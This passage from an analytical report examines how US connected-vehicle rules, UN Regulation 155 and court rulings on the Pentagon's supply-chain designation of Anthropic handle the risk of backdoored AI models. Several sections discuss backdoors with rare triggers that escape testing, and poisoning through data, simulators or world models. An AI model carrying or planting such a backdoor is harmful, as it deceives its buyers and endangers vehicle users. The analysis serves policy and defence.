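- **Open-source software** is exempt if all its human-readable source code is available. Nobody can read a network's weights in that sense, so a driving model with public weights may not qualify.
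- **Older components** are exempt if they date from before 17 March 2026 and no covered supplier has altered them since. This makes sense if the danger lies in future updates. But if a Chinese company finished a checkpoint in February 2026 and an American carmaker then trained it further, the checkpoint would apparently be exempt, along with any backdoor already in it.

The software ban begins with model year 2027, and the limits on connectivity hardware begin with model year 2030. The rule does not cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg).

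### Ford's application

A carmaker can apply for permission to make a sale that the rule would otherwise ban. Ford has done so for the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China. Ford develops the car's software in the US but installs it in China, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026). Ford was likely to begin importing the 2027 model in January. *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) still described Ford as having requested authorisation on 1 December.

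The rule is broad enough to cover this case even though the software's developer is American. Someone at the factory could replace the software, but Ford could detect this by comparing the installed files with its originals. Applicants can propose such checks, and the bureau considers them when deciding on an application. The bureau therefore considers technical safeguards mainly when a carmaker admits to a link with China or Russia. It doesn't publish its decisions, so other carmakers can't learn which safeguards it found sufficient.

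Legislation proposed in Congress would extend the restrictions by adding ownership thresholds, which could affect carmakers headquartered outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*).

### UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155, which the European Union and Japan apply but the United States does not, names no country. To get a new type of vehicle approved, a carmaker must show the authorities that it has a system for managing cyber risks throughout the vehicle's life, and that it has identified and managed the risks from its suppliers. The regulation's list of threats includes software corrupted before an update and employees who abuse their access to the servers that support vehicles.

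Under UN Regulation 155, a carmaker buying a policy from a British trainer would have to consider the trainer's security, whereas the American rule requires it only to confirm that the trainer has no covered ties. But the UN regulation leaves much to the carmaker's judgement and doesn't prescribe a test for backdoors in weights. It also relies on information from suppliers, and a supplier acting under orders from its government could provide satisfactory paperwork for a backdoored policy.

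### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In March 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had been supplying the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, through partners since 2025. Its terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth made the designation after the department had demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic had refused.

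Anthropic describes this as a dispute over those two restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not safe enough for these uses and offered to help it switch suppliers.

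The government argued that a supplier able to influence its model could interfere with military operations. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the department would be using a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government never produced evidence of a backdoor in Claude.

The government's argument also changed during the case. At first, officials said Anthropic might shut Claude down or alter it during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access, change or switch off a model once the department has deployed it, and the government didn't rebut this. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. That threat is much closer to the backdoors that researchers study, because the trainer would need no access to the model after delivery.

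### Two courts and two definitions

On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled for Anthropic. Section 3252, the law at issue, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would do this secretly. She noted that many suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that only Anthropic's questions and public disagreement set it apart. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The day after the designation became final, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

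Lin also observed that the government hadn't explained why its own tests would fail to reveal hidden biases. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real use. The government could have cited research on backdoors, since such tests would probably miss a behaviour with a rare trigger. But this is true of every supplier's models, so it would not justify singling out Anthropic.

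On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever.

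In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law covers deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two courts disagree less about supply-chain risk than the results suggest. The courts do disagree about free speech. The appeals court found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

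On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court probably will.

The laws differ in whom they treat as a threat:

| Law | Who can be the threat | Does motive matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Connected-vehicle rule | A supplier tied to China or Russia | No, the tie is enough |
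| Section 3252, as the California court read it | An adversary who might secretly sabotage a system | Yes |
| The 2018 law, as the appeals court read it | Anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | Any supplier, employee or outsider | No |

The appeals court's reading could apply to almost any AI company, because every trainer decides how its next model will behave. The reading therefore doesn't help a buyer work out which trainers might misuse that power.

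### What a rule about identity catches and misses

A rule based on the supplier's identity works best against a supplier that is hostile, or that its government can coerce. The defender doesn't need the weights, a clean environment or much computing power to apply it. It would stop even a backdoor that cryptography makes undetectable, if the attacker's only way in is to sell the policy.

How much a carmaker gains from the rule depends on where it would otherwise have bought its software. Suppose, for illustration, that one policy in 100 from covered suppliers has a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 from everyone else. A carmaker that has to switch suppliers reduces its risk by 90%, while one that already used an approved supplier gains nothing and still faces the one-in-1,000 risk, which comes entirely from attackers the rule doesn't cover.

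Those attackers include a malicious employee, an intruder on the training machines, and a stranger who publishes poisoned data that the trainer later collects. A foreign government could use any of these methods if it could no longer sell software directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that China has already placed malware on American infrastructure networks. A state that can do that might also be able to break into an approved trainer's systems without making the carmaker's declaration inaccurate.

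The connected-vehicle rule also covers only software that runs in the car. An American company could train its driving policy with a Chinese simulator, world model or video footage, none of which would be installed in a vehicle. Researchers have planted backdoors through all three, but the rule's definition of covered software doesn't appear to include them.
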